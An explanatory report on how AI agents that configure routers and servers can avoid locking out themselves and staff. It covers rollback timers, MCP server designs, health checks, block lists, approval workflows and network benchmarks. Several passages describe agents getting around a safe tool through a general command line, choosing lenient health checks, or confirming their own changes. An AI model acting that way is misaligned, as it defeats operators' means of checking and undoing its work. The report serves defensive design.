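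Longer procedures can go into a skill, a folder of instructions that the agent loads when a task needs it. Cisco's *Make AI Agent Skills That Work the Way You Do* describes Iris, a skill for network operations. Iris has the agent investigate, check the conditions for the change, propose exact commands, wait for a person's approval, run the commands, check the result and write up the ticket. Skills can also include scripts, which Cisco recommends for steps that must run the same way every time.

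*SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents with and without expert-prepared skills on 87 tasks, and the skills raised performance by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Concise procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation, which is encouraging because these conventions are short.

But the agent has to load the skill first. By default it sees only the skill's name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, and it decides from these whether to read the rest. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude loaded all the relevant skills in only 49 percent of runs, even though they were in its working environment. Adding irrelevant skills cut this to 31 percent. If a site describes its lockout skill as "for firewall changes", an agent changing a default route might never open it.

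The instructions may also be incomplete. *Change Verification*, a published skill for Cisco, Juniper and Arista equipment, prescribes `commit confirmed 5` on Junos. It states that Cisco has no native equivalent and has the agent apply the change and check it immediately. The main procedure mentions neither the revert timer nor the scheduled reload in Cisco's IOS. For Arista, the procedure ends with a plain `commit`, although Arista's switches have a commit timer. After the change, the agent compares routes, neighbouring routers, interface errors and settings with their earlier values, but doesn't test a new login. An agent could follow this skill exactly and still lock itself out of a Cisco router.

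Instructions go out of date too. Stale documentation accounted for 48 of the 118 failures in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's list, more than any other group, though 35 of the 48 came from a single day of audits. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 searched the files for 47 known stale statements, it found about half per run. A context file with an outdated management address could be worse than having no file.

Many sites may not have written a lockout rule. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), summarising earlier surveys of software projects, notes that context files are the most common way to instruct coding agents but rarely contain security rules. Skills and other advanced methods appear in fewer than 20 percent of projects. The surveys didn't cover network teams, which may differ.

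### Following a rule through a long task

Graf reports that the best models consistently follow the rules in context files throughout long sessions. Controlled studies of coding agents report less favourable results.

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Anthropic's coding agent to begin every function (a named block of code) with a particular comment. The agent did so for about 60 to 68 percent of functions in the main comparisons, and never added the comment without the instruction. The length of the configuration file and the instruction's position in it made no detectable difference.

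Compliance tended to fall as a session went on, with the odds dropping by an average of 5.6 percent for each additional function. At that rate, an agent that starts at 70 percent compliance would be at about 57 percent ten functions later. The decline varied a lot between tasks, and McMillan noticed it during the analysis rather than setting out to test it. The agent also complied less when it reworked an existing page (45 percent) than when it built a new one (71 percent). That comparison covers only one pair of tasks, but most network administration consists of changing something that already exists.

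*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a wider range of rules, and the models followed between 72 and 86 percent of them. Every model did worse on rules that went against what it would do unprompted, by about six points on average. A rule to set a timer may well be one of these if the model habitually types `commit`. Another model judged most of the results, and replacing that judge changed many verdicts, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

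In a separate experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents given conflicting instructions generally prioritized system prompts, project files and user requests over the descriptions of tools and skills. A site that wants agents to follow its timer rule in such a conflict should therefore put the rule in the context file.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 written instructions in real software projects against the changes that agents had made. Of these instructions, 54 percent were followed in every change examined, 37 percent in none, and the rest in some. Half of the instructions had three or fewer changes to check, which exaggerates the split, but the split remained when the researchers left out the instructions with the fewest changes.

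If agents treat network rules in the same all-or-nothing way, an operator could learn a lot by watching a few harmless changes. The operator would have to read the command log, because a router's final settings look the same whether or not the agent used a timer. Voria and colleagues had the same problem with instructions such as "run the linter" (a linter checks code for errors), because following them leaves no trace in the finished files.

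Skipping a rollback timer does no harm unless the change also goes wrong. Suppose an agent skips the timer on one risky change in five and breaks its own access on one in fifty. If the two errors are independent, one risky change in 250 ends in a lockout that doesn't reverse itself. The rate would probably be higher, because an agent that doesn't notice that a change affects its own connection is more likely both to skip the timer and to break its access.

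The newest model that McMillan tested, Claude Opus 4.7, complied in about 82 percent of the functions it wrote, compared with 68 percent for Sonnet 4.6 under the same instructions. Opus 4.7 ran on a different version of the agent software, which may explain some of the difference. Still, its higher rate favours the view that better models will solve the problem.

### Warnings at the moment of the change

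An agent reads the output of each command before it chooses the next one, so it doesn't have to remember a warning in that output over a long session. UFW's prompt about disrupting SSH and iptables-apply's question about new connections both work this way.

One of the mistakes Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed was forgetting to update some counts in the documentation after adding a file. Sonnet 5.5 repeated it in all three runs without the fix, a program that rejected the agent's work and printed the lines at fault and the correct number. With the fix, the agent corrected every count in both of the runs it completed. By contrast, a written rule about estimating how long a task would take made no difference to an older model. The counts program blocked the work as well as printing a message, so the test doesn't isolate the message's effect.

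Many dangerous commands print no warning. For example, Junos accepts a plain `commit` of a filter that blocks the operator, and iptables accepts a DROP policy. If a command breaks the connection immediately, a message printed afterwards can't reach the agent. An agent that has learned from tutorials may also answer "y" to UFW's prompt without checking the rules.

*AgentGuard* (2026) describes a way to deliver written rules at about the same moment. Its developers analysed 461 recorded failures of coding agents and condensed them into 15 detailed guardrails, with conditions and exceptions. The system classifies the user's request and loads only the matching guardrails before the agent uses a tool. This avoids burying the rule in a long file, but it depends on correct classification, and a request to "tidy up unused addresses" might not bring up a guardrail about lockouts.

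### Recognising the agent's own connection

A rule about changes that could cut off an agent's own access is useful only if the agent can recognize those changes. Ganjian's lab shows how hard this can be. The agent program ran on a Windows laptop and used a model from OpenAI. It reached the MCP server through an SSH tunnel, because firewalls blocked the direct port, and the MCP server reached the routers over a separate management network. Ganjian gave the model a diagram of the lab, and the model described it almost perfectly. But the diagram left out the management network, so it didn't show the model how its own commands reached the routers.

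Suppose a user asks this agent to restrict SSH on a router to the office's addresses. The agent may know that a mistake could lock it out, but not that the MCP server connects from outside the office range. It could find out by listing the router's current sessions. A written instruction can trigger that check if it requires the agent to list the sessions and identify its own before changing any filter, route, interface, login setting or account. To follow the instruction, the agent has to recognise a type of setting, which is easier than tracing a path through the network.

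Using a timer for every commit avoids the question, but it requires an extra command each time and will undo a good change if the agent doesn't confirm it.

Confirming a change properly also requires knowledge that the text may not supply. Juniper's standard MCP server opens a new connection for each command, so a successful follow-up command shows that a new login works. Graf's improved version saves time by keeping connections open and reusing them for 600 seconds by default, which is also Junos's default time limit for confirming a commit. A follow-up command could therefore succeed over the old connection while the router refuses every new one, and the model would get the same output whether or not new logins work.

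Sometimes an agent knows what to do but has no tool for doing it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested coding agents with written guidelines for cautious behaviour. In several categories of misbehaviour, the agents did worse with the guidelines alone than without them. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the precise actions the guidelines called for and the coarse, general-purpose tools the agents had. The guidelines helped when the agents also had suitable tools. An agent whose only commit tool applies changes immediately would be in a similar position if its context file called for a timer.

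### Learning from a lockout

An engineer who has driven for hours to fix a lockout caused by a typo has a strong reason to use a timer next time, but an agent without lasting memory won't remember the lockout in its next session. Osmani argues in *Agent Skills* that agents, like junior engineers, skip preparatory work because nobody sees it in the result. Agents are rewarded for completing the task, whether or not they took precautions.

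Reinforcement learning could expose a model to the missing consequences. The model attempts tasks in a test environment, a program scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer could include simulated servers that become unreachable after a bad firewall rule.

Training would teach the precaution only if the score made it worthwhile. Suppose a completed change earns 1 point, a lockout earns 0, and using a timer loses *c* points for the extra time. If committing without a timer causes a lockout with probability *p*, it earns 1 − *p* on average. If the timer always lets the agent recover and finish the task, using it earns 1 − *c*. Training then favours the timer only when *p* is greater than *c*, so if mistakes are rare in the practice tasks, the model learns to skip it. Deducting *L* points for each lockout changes the condition to *p*(1 + *L*)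 > *c*, so with a large enough penalty, training favours the timer even when mistakes are rare.

Model developers measure more than task completion. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the software company Cursor, describes separate tests of how well the model follows rules and skills and how it handles interruptions. A lockout test would fit among these, and may become more useful because, according to the report, developers increasingly have agents run long series of commands.

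A site can also pass on experience in writing. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents succeeded on 69.6 percent of attempts with a skill distilled from earlier runs, and on 64.1 percent with the full records of those runs. A short note about last month's lockout might therefore help more than the whole log, but it has to be written well. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), reviewing the SkillsBench results, reports that skills written by the model itself did not replace those prepared by people. It also leaves open whether an agent's memory of a past success can substitute for a skill.

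If an agent keeps its notes on the server it has just locked itself out of, it can't record what happened, and a person has to recover the notes or write the lesson. The lessons also accumulate. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi turned repeatable mistakes into written rules or automatic checks, the rule text grew from about 4,900 words to 17,400 in 18 days before a manual clean-up.

### Starting with read-only access

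Despite this confidence in what models have learned, Graf advises newcomers to back written rules with technical limits. The suggested guardrails include "DO NOT modify router configurations", and Graf also recommends giving the MCP server read-only credentials at first and optionally removing the tool that commits changes. The read-only credentials prevent a bad commit even if the model breaks every written rule.

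Read-only access also lets the operator safely find out what the model has learned. The operator can ask for a change to the filter that protects the router's management address and read the commands the agent proposes. A careful agent would ask where its own connection comes from, propose `commit confirmed`, and plan a new login before confirming. If it proposes a plain `commit`, the operator can add a rule to the context file and ask again in a fresh session.

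An agent that proposes good changes in a short trial may not be as careful at the end of a long task. Requiring approval for each change doesn't guarantee that care either if the person approving stops reading. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites Anthropic figures showing that users approved 93 percent of an agent's permission requests. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything could easily approve a plain `commit` too.

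## The case for building the conventions into agents' tools

A written rule protects a router only if the agent follows it. If the tool's code sets the timer, every change made through the tool gets one, including changes the agent has wrongly judged harmless. The agent doesn't need to have read about lockouts, loaded the right skill or worked out how its own connection reaches the router.

The tool can also confirm the change, a step that people forget. The engineer in DeLong's thread needed an egg timer as a reminder, but a program can confirm the change as soon as its test succeeds.

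How much protection this gives depends on what the developer built. Several MCP servers let agents change settings on Juniper routers, and they differ a great deal.

### How push_config makes a change

junos-mcp is an MCP server from an independent developer, and `push_config` is its tool for changing settings. According to shigechika, in *push_config*, a normal change goes through these steps:

1. The tool locks the router's configuration.
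2. It loads the agent's new lines into the candidate configuration.
3. It produces a diff, a list of the differences between the draft and the current settings.
4. The router checks the draft for errors.
5. The tool sends a confirmed commit, with a limit of one minute unless the agent sets another.
6. It runs a health check.
7. If the check passes, the tool confirms the commit. If the check fails, the tool sends no confirmation, and the router restores the old settings when the time runs out.
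8. The tool unlocks the configuration.

By default the tool does a dry run, which shows the diff without committing it. The agent has to set `dry_run` to false to make a change. The package's May 2026 PyPI page, *junos-mcp*, lists the same default for installing firmware and scheduling reboots. Socket's *junos-mcp* page shows that version 0.17.1 still had this default in August.

An agent could learn to turn off the dry run every time, but the tool has no option for a plain commit. The nearest option, `no_commit`, deliberately skips the confirmation so that the router always rolls back, which is useful for restarting a service that has no restart command.

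The health check is the weak part because it can miss a change that affects only new logins. By default, the tool requests the router's uptime over the open session, which catches a wrong address or route that breaks that session. But suppose an agent replaces the SSH key that lets junos-mcp into the router and makes a mistake in the new one. The router checks keys only at login, so the open session keeps working, the router reports its uptime, and the tool confirms the change. junos-mcp reuses open connections but replaces any that have been idle for more than 60 seconds. When the agent next needs the router after such a gap, junos-mcp tries to log in again and fails, with no rollback pending.

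An administrator can make junos-mcp open a fresh connection for every call, but that wouldn't help here because the commit and the health check happen in the same call.

Until version 0.11.0 the default check was a ping. The uptime request doesn't depend on pings getting through, so the tool should undo fewer good changes. An agent can supply a list of other checks, but the tool tries them in order and accepts the first success, so adding a stricter test doesn't make the check stricter. For example, if a ping to a distant server fails but the uptime request succeeds, the tool confirms the change.

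### How Juniper's own server makes a change

Juniper's official MCP server makes changes with `load_and_commit_config`, the tool from Ganjian's lab. In the source code published by January 2026, the tool locked the configuration, loaded the new lines and produced a diff. It then sent a plain commit, so a change that cut the connection would not be reversed automatically.

As documented in February 2026, Juniper's *junos-mcp-server* relied on a warning that users should always review the configuration a model generates. By March, Juniper had added block lists. An administrator writes patterns in a file named `block.cfg`, and the tool compares every submitted line with them. If any line matches, the tool rejects the whole request before loading anything. A second file, `block.cmd`, does the same for operational commands, which act on the router without changing its settings.

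Block lists work well for things an agent should never do. Juniper's examples cover changing the root password or another user's credentials, switching the router off, and erasing it. A rejected line never takes effect, so there is nothing to undo.

But the example list for settings has no pattern for interfaces, routes or firewall filters, though changes to these cause many lockouts. In the earlier example, someone typed 198.51.10 instead of 198.51.100 in a filter that limits SSH to the office. That line matches none of the example patterns, so Juniper's server would commit it, and the lockout would last until somebody reached the router another way. With `push_config`, the same filter would cut the open session, the health check would fail, and the router would restore the old settings after about a minute.

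An administrator could block all changes to filters, but then the agent couldn't do any legitimate work on them. The administrator can use a pattern to detect a type of setting, but not to check whether an address is the right one.

Patterns can also miss alternative wordings of the lines they are meant to stop. Junos accepts shortened keywords, so `set sys root-auth` means the same as `set system root-authentication`. As of November 2026, the documentation in Juniper's *Junos MCP Server* says the patterns match such abbreviations. The March version doesn't mention them, so the short form may have got through at first. The example patterns for settings also begin with `set`, so as written they wouldn't match a `delete` line that removes the same credentials.

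The November documentation still describes no rollback timer. By then the server reused connections idle for up to 300 seconds by default. As with Graf's version, a follow-up command may therefore run over the old login without testing whether a new one would work.

### Logging in again before confirming

Glama's *juniper-junos-mcp* describes a third server, which separates proposing a change from applying it. The agent submits its configuration lines, and the server returns the router's own diff with an ID. To apply the change, the agent sends only that ID, so it can't commit anything it hasn't previewed. The server rejects the request if 30 minutes have passed or if someone has changed the running configuration since the preview.

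The server then sends a confirmed commit with a five-minute limit, opens a new session and confirms only if the router answers. With the faulty SSH key, the new login would fail and the router would restore the old key within five minutes. The developer has to program the opening of the new session. All three servers use PyEZ, Juniper's Python library, and Juniper's *Use Junos PyEZ to Commit the Configuration* says that a program that loses its connection must open a new one itself.

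The model still writes the settings, and a valid but wrong line can remain on the router for a few minutes. In the developer's view, the router's diff and rollback timer, not the model, "make config changes survivable".

### Checking a change before it takes effect

A check before the commit could prevent a lockout that a timer would only shorten. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 sources on running networks and cloud services with language models. They recommend a "verification wall" between an agent's proposals and the live system. Programs outside the model check each proposed change against the site's policies and against conditions that must always hold, and the agent can't skip these checks. If the change passes, the system applies it to a small part of the network first, monitors for problems and rolls it back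 if any appear.

For lockouts, one such condition might be "the office and the MCP server can open SSH connections to this router". Programs such as Batfish build a model of the network from draft configurations and work out which packets would get through. Such a check would reject the filter with the mistyped address before anyone lost access.

Somebody has to write the condition, including the correct addresses. Bilal and colleagues point out that passing a check guarantees only what the check models, and that old data or a fault in the checker can let a bad change through. A model of packet filtering wouldn't reveal a faulty SSH key, so the site would still need a timer.

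Applying a change to one device first limits the damage from whatever the checks miss. In the January code, Juniper's server had a second tool that could apply one template to a list of routers, with a plain commit on each. If the template contained the mistyped filter, the tool would lose contact with the first router, record an error and go on to the next, so one request could lock the agent out of every router on the list.

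The survey gives little evidence that the full procedure works with agents. It found 13 operational systems that researchers or companies had evaluated, of which eight only read data and five could propose or make limited changes. None of the evaluations followed a change through proposal, independent checking, execution and rollback. The recommendation is based mainly on older network engineering, where each part of the procedure has a longer track record.

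### Undo tools that the agent has to call

Researchers have also built undo functions for agents, but few would be able to undo a change on a router that has stopped responding. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer works had a mechanism for reversing effects on outside systems, such as payments or deletions.

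*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working environment and conversation together to an earlier checkpoint, while keeping notes on what went wrong. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's tool calls into transactions and holds back their effects, so that it can cancel the whole group. In 15 trials without a language model, its median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. Some of its modes also cut the text the model processed by about a quarter, so a safeguard doesn't have to increase the model's workload. But Cordon's rollback trials restored files in a workspace that the program could still reach. A bad filter on a router can cut off that access, so the program that restores the old settings has to be on the router.

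*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool and instructions to call it when an approach is no longer worth continuing. This could help an agent abandon a poor plan, but it wouldn't help with a lockout, because the agent has to notice the problem and then get the request through. A rollback timer on the router undoes the change without a request.

*NaSh* (2025) proposes a design closer to the operators' conventions, in which every call to an outside service would return an "undo context" stating how to reverse the action and by when. If one action triggers several others, the earliest deadline applies to all of them. An agent that had started a five-minute timer on one router and a ten-minute timer on another would learn that it had five minutes to test both.

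### Who should confirm the change

The three Juniper servers test access in different ways, but each runs the test from the MCP server. Whether that is enough depends on where the agent is and who else needs to log in.

Juniper Community's *testing bgp roles rfc 9234 with the jmcp server* (2026) describes a lab in which the model's client program and Juniper's MCP server ran on the same laptop, separate from the routers. If an agent in this setup blocked the laptop's address, it would lose its connection and couldn't confirm the change, so a confirmed commit would roll back. A new login from the laptop tests the route to the router, the router's filter, the SSH service and the agent's account.

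That test protects the agent's access, but it protects other people's access only if they connect by the same path. Suppose the agent restricts SSH to the laptop's address. Its new login succeeds and it confirms the change, but every colleague who connects from elsewhere is locked out. The agent can still undo the restriction if someone notices and asks it to.

Suppose a user asks an agent running on a Linux server to secure that server. The agent schedules a job to undo its changes in ten minutes, then turns on the UFW firewall but forgets the rule that allows SSH. UFW now refuses new connections from outside. The agent doesn't notice, because its commands run in a local shell and its messages to the model are outgoing traffic, which UFW still allows. It checks that sshd is running and listening on port 22. It also opens an SSH connection from the server to itself, which works because UFW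 allows connections from a machine to itself. The agent then cancels the undo job, so new SSH connections from outside stay blocked.

The agent's tests were accurate, but none of them connected through the firewall from outside. By confirming the change, the agent also cancelled the undo job that would have let people back in. But it still has a working shell on the locked server, so if the user can message it through a web page or an app, they can ask it to add the missing rule.

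**A separate program can test a fresh login.** Suppose the same site runs a small test program on an office computer. After each change, the program opens a new SSH connection to the server with an account like those the staff use, and it cancels the undo job only if the login succeeds. In the UFW example, the login would fail, so the undo job would reopen the firewall after ten minutes. Serokell's deploy-rs runs a similar test from the operator's computer.

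The agent must not be able to confirm the change itself, or it might do so before the test finishes. On a device that supports NETCONF's persist token, the agent tooling can give the token to the test program without showing it to the model. On a Linux server, an agent with full administrator rights could cancel any undo job, so the agent needs a more limited account.

The table shows what each test covers and whose access it protects.

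| Test before confirming | Path it covers | Whose access it protects |
|---|---|---|
| `push_config` requests the uptime over its open session. | The existing connection from the MCP server | The agent's current session, but not its next login |
| juniper-junos-mcp opens a new session. | Route, filter, SSH service and account, from the MCP server | The agent's, and that of people who share its path |
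| An agent tests from a shell on the changed server. | Programs on the server itself | Nobody's remote access |
| A separate program logs in from the office. | Route, firewall, SSH service and a staff-type account, from the office | That of staff who log in from the office with similar accounts |

Someone on call at home may connect through a VPN, so protecting their access requires another test from outside the office. Each extra test can also fail. If the office computer is switched off, for example, the server will undo every change, including the good ones.

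### Ways around the safe tool

An agent that has both a safe tool and a general command line can make the same change through either, and it may bypass the safeguard without intending to. If `push_config` returns an error, the agent might look for another tool to finish its task. junos-mcp leaves some room for this because its tools for running `show` commands accept operational commands in general, according to Socket, and no timer reverses those.

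The usual answer is to remove the tool that runs arbitrary commands. juniper-junos-mcp has no such tool, and its developer fixed the command behind each read operation. Bilal and colleagues likewise advise against giving agents broad shell access by default. Without a general tool, an agent can't handle tasks the developer didn't foresee, but that may be acceptable on a router with a few routine jobs.

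This is harder on Linux servers, where administrators do most of their work in a shell. A site could instead have a program outside the agent's control save the firewall and SSH settings at the start of each session and schedule them to be restored. The agent could then use any command, and a person or a test program would decide at the end whether to keep the changes. This wouldn't recover deleted files or repair a damaged login program, but it would undo many ordinary mistakes.

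Block lists have a similar gap, because they stop only the changes somebody thought to list. With an allow list, the administrator names the settings the agent may change, such as the text descriptions of interfaces, and the tool rejects everything else. If the administrator leaves out a harmless setting, the agent can't change it until somebody extends the list, which is a much smaller problem than a lockout. Allow lists suit narrow, repetitive work, but any permitted setting that could cut the connection still needs a timer.

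### When the tool confirms a bad change

A tool that always sets a timer can still make a lockout permanent if its health check passes a broken state. In the earlier illustration, an agent that skipped one timer in five and broke its access on one risky change in fifty caused a lasting lockout on one risky change in 250. If the tool's check misses one broken connection in ten, the rate falls to one in 500. If the check misses more than one in five, the tool causes more lasting lockouts than the agent, assuming the agent tests properly whenever it sets a timer.

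The quality of the health check matters about as much as the timer. The developer should choose the check, because `push_config` lets the agent supply its own, and an agent could pick a command that almost always succeeds.

If an agent's instructions end every change with a confirmation, the agent may also send one without looking at the test results, much as people type `commit and-quit` from habit. When the tool links the confirmation to a test result, as juniper-junos-mcp does, the agent no longer handles that step.

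An agent can confirm a pending commit by accident, because both `commit check` on Junos and PyEZ's `commit_check()` do so. Shaw said in lyndon's thread that many engineers don't know this. In the January code, the dry run in Juniper's template tool called `commit_check()`, so an agent that had made a confirmed commit some other way and then previewed its next change might have confirmed the first one. `push_config` reduces this risk by keeping the configuration locked until it has confirmed the commit or given up.

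### Keeping the permission with people

Some operators would rather not let agents change the management path at all. The simplest way to prevent this is to give agents read-only credentials, as Graf recommends for newcomers. Glama's page for juniper-junos-mcp also recommends them unless the operator specifically wants the agent to make changes, even though the server has a rollback timer.

A read-only agent can still find the cause of a fault, write the new settings and explain them, leaving a person to apply them. The evidence is also strongest for read-only agents, since most of the systems in Bilal and colleagues' survey only read data. The disadvantage is that repairs take longer. If a link fails at three in the morning, the agent has to wake somebody up to move traffic that it could have moved in a minute with write access.

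Another arrangement lets the agent make changes after a person approves them. The *junos network* skill from skills.sh, written for agents that use Juniper's server, has them go through a change request in ServiceNow, a ticketing system, before every commit. But a skill is only text, so the agent might skip the request unless the tool refuses to commit without one. juniper-junos-mcp doesn't ask for approval itself. The names of its two risky tools begin with `write_` so that the program running the agent can stop and ask for approval, but each site has to make sure that its program does so.

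Approval takes people's time. If an agent makes 40 changes a day and a person needs three minutes to read each one, the reviews take two hours. The reviewer will probably start to skim, and could then miss an error like the one in the filter example, where the wrong address differs from the right one by a single digit. Bilal and colleagues suggest giving the reviewer a fixed set of documents instead of a chat transcript: the diff, the checks the change has passed, the plan for a gradual rollout and the conditions for rolling back. That makes a careful review easier, but the reviewer can still skim.

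Requiring approval only for changes to the management path would eliminate most of the review time. If two of the 40 changes affect that path, the reviews take six minutes. But the tool then has to recognise those two, which brings back the problem of incomplete lists. The administrator should therefore require approval by default and exempt the kinds of change known to be harmless.

A person can also confirm the change. The agent sends a confirmed commit with a ten-minute limit and asks the reviewer to log in from their own computer. If the login works, the reviewer confirms. This tests the access of someone who must not be locked out, and if the reviewer ignores the message, the change rolls back instead of causing a lockout. Somebody has to be available during those ten minutes, so this method suits planned maintenance better than repairs in the middle of the night.

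## Whether agents apply the conventions in tests and in practice

An agent may explain `commit confirmed` correctly when asked and still type a plain `commit` during a job. People who think agents pick up the conventions from text disagree with people who think tools have to supply them about how often this happens. The most direct evidence would be a count of what agents do when a task could cut off their own access and nobody has warned them. Several recent studies come close by measuring how well agents configure networks, what they break along the way, and whether they act on risks they have noticed.

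### Configuring emulated routers

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on small networks of emulated routers, which run manufacturers' router software on ordinary computers. It adapted exercises from manuals, tutorials and community labs into 96 task templates. Each template has five instances with different addresses and settings, which makes memorised answers less useful. Four models attempted all 480 instances twice, once with "thinking" (extra written reasoning) on and once with it off, making 3,840 runs.

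An agent had 20 turns in which it could read a router's configuration, apply commands, run diagnostic commands, wait, or submit its work. Hidden tests then checked the network's behavior, such as which route a router chose, and a run succeeded only if it passed every test.

| Model | Thinking | Runs passed | Runs that hit the 20-turn limit | Commands rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8B | Off | 4.6% | 83.3% | 45.5% |
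| qwen3-8B | On | 9.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| qwen3-32B | Off | 23.3% | 47.3% | 9.0% |
| qwen3-32B | On | 42.1% | 20.8% | 13.9% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | Off | 65.6% | 35.0% | 2.7% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | On | 79.4% | 24.6% | 3.8% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | Off | 85.2% | 23.5% | 2.0% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | On | 73.8% | 13.1% | 1.9% |

Excluding reading configurations and submitting, about 52 to 59 percent of the DeepSeek models' actions were checks. The smallest model spent a far larger share of its actions on changes. The instructions required agents to make sure they had fully achieved each goal before moving on, but did not specify how much to check. This supports the view that stronger models have learned careful habits from text.

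Checking after a change helps only if the agent can still send commands. In one run that Liu and colleagues reproduce in full, an agent had to hide one of the networks on a router called Core from a router called Eason. Its first attempt, on turn 5, hid the network from a third router, Aria, and replaced an earlier rule without warning. The agent noticed the problem on turn 8, read Core's configuration, removed the faulty rule and then passed every test.

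The run passed every test, but if the agent had been managing Core through Aria, using Core's address on the hidden network, turn 5 would have cut its connection. The faulty rule was on Core, so the agent would have needed another way in to remove it, perhaps through one of Core's other addresses.

It is unclear whether any agent in this test could have lost its connection, because the paper doesn't explain how the test program reached the routers. The emulator, GNS3, offers a console connection to each router, which would keep working even if a route were wrong. The tasks also cover routing and tunnels, not login services or accounts. *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related test but does not specify the connection method. It suggests that a person should approve high-impact changes.

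The agents also had no obvious way to use a timer, even if they knew both conventions. The instructions required all commands except configuration commands to be read-only, which ruled out `reload in` on Cisco's IOS. The test program entered configuration mode by itself, so an agent couldn't set a revert timer when entering it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't cover rollback procedures.

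The hidden tests might also have missed a lockout. They checked for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly prohibited something, so a run could pass even if it broke access somewhere else.

### Why the agents failed

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into four types and gave an example of each, though no counts:

- **Lack of knowledge.** Asked to combine several routes into one in the routing protocol RIP, an agent used a workaround from other protocols instead of RIP's own command.
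- **Unproductive hesitation.** An agent kept checking its connections to neighbouring networks but never finished setting them up.
- **Giving up early.** An agent's first reply was in the wrong format. It responded to the error by submitting on its second turn, with nothing configured.
- **Departing from the task.** The task specified addresses beginning with 192.168, and the agent replaced them with its own scheme beginning with 10.

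Reading more about lockouts would mainly help with the first type of failure. An agent that departs from the task could put a familiar-looking address in an SSH filter and lock everyone out, even if it understood `commit confirmed` well. A rollback timer handles giving up early better than the other failures, because the device removes a change that nobody confirms. But an agent that hesitates loses a good change if it is still checking when the timer runs out.

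The results give a rough idea of how often an agent might make a working change but fail to confirm it. With thinking off, deepseek-v4-pro left the network in the right state in 85.2 percent of runs but submitted correct work in only 73.1 percent. The difference of about 12 percentage points comes from runs where the agent fixed the network but ran out of turns before submitting. If the change had depended on submission for confirmation, about one run in eight would have lost a working change. A tool that confirms as soon as its own test succeeds would avoid this.

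### Measuring the damage along the way

Agents can also do harm before they reach a correct result, so *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) checked for harm after every step. The agents planned capacity for a data centre, repaired faulty routing in an emulated network, and corrected the rules that control traffic between the parts of a web application. A run counted as safe only if every step met the task's constraints. In the routing tasks, a change had to improve the network without causing a new problem.

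The researchers tested five agents, based on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. Their average correctness was 24 percent, and none reached 60 percent. Some agents reached the right answer by unsafe steps, while others avoided harm but didn't repair the fault in an acceptable time. After further training, only a model trained on tasks of every difficulty became reliably more correct on new ones, but the model trained on the simplest tasks generalised best on safety. Developers therefore can't assume that training agents to finish more tasks will also make them safer.

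The routing tasks are relevant to lockouts because, as Liu and colleagues note, agents used Linux commands such as `iptables` and `ip route`. NetArena's step-by-step standard would probably fail the run in which the agent hid a network from the wrong router. But it would not distinguish a mistake that a timer reversed after a minute from one that lasted all day, so a test of lockouts has to record how long access was lost.

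*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) tested four agents on multi-step network configuration and reported "stark deficiencies" in them.

*Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 231 broken sets of router configurations. The largest network had 754 routers and other nodes, and the configurations had up to 200,000 lines. The agents edited a working copy and had 30 steps. The researchers then used the network-checking program Batfish to compare the repaired network with the intended one.

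The researchers measured safety with a regression rate. If a repair fixes *F* broken requirements, leaves *U* unfixed and breaks *R* that were working before, the regression rate is *R* / (*F* + *U* + *R*). The fix score is *F* / (*F* + *U* + *R*). For the two models they examined most closely, they compared agents that could call Batfish during a repair with agents that couldn't.

| Model | Batfish available | Fix score | Regression rate |
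|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 20.0% | 2.9% |

Batfish cut the regression rate by about 70 percent for GPT-5 mini and by half for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5 mini also fixed less with Batfish, which Asadli and colleagues attribute to more cautious editing. That caution would usually be worthwhile when a change risks a lockout, since an unfinished repair can wait and an unreachable router may need a site visit. The agents chose when to call Batfish, so running the check automatically every time might have prevented more damage. No agent could lock itself out in this study, because none of the edits reached a live device.

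### Noticing a risk and acting on it

An agent can skip a precaution because it doesn't notice the danger, or notice the danger and go ahead anyway. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures in *AURA-Eval*. They took 157 records of agents at work in which an ordinary request led towards accidental harm, stopped each record just before a risky decision, and had a model write the next thought and action. They varied one feature at a time, such as how many people the action affects or whether anyone can undo it, to produce 1,249 test items for 20 models. Three of the 20 models also served as judges, and the researchers found no detectable bias towards models from the judges' own makers.

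How often the strongest group, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted unsafely depended mainly on whether there was a safe way to do what the user had asked. When there was, these models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 percent of cases. When there wasn't, and the right response was to warn, ask or suggest something else, they did so in 27 to 40 percent. General-purpose models with downloadable weights did much worse, acting unsafely in 12 to 22 percent of cases with a safe option and 58 to 83 percent of cases without one.

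A change that could cut off an agent's own access usually has a safe version, provided that the agent's tools include it. One example is `commit confirmed`, which reverses a change unless it is confirmed within a set time. If an agent's only tool applies changes immediately, it may have to stop and question the request, which the tested models did less reliably than choosing a safe option. The comparison is loose, because the test items came from home devices, finance and other fields as well as computing. But it suggests that a tool with a timer could help even an agent that has to choose to use it.

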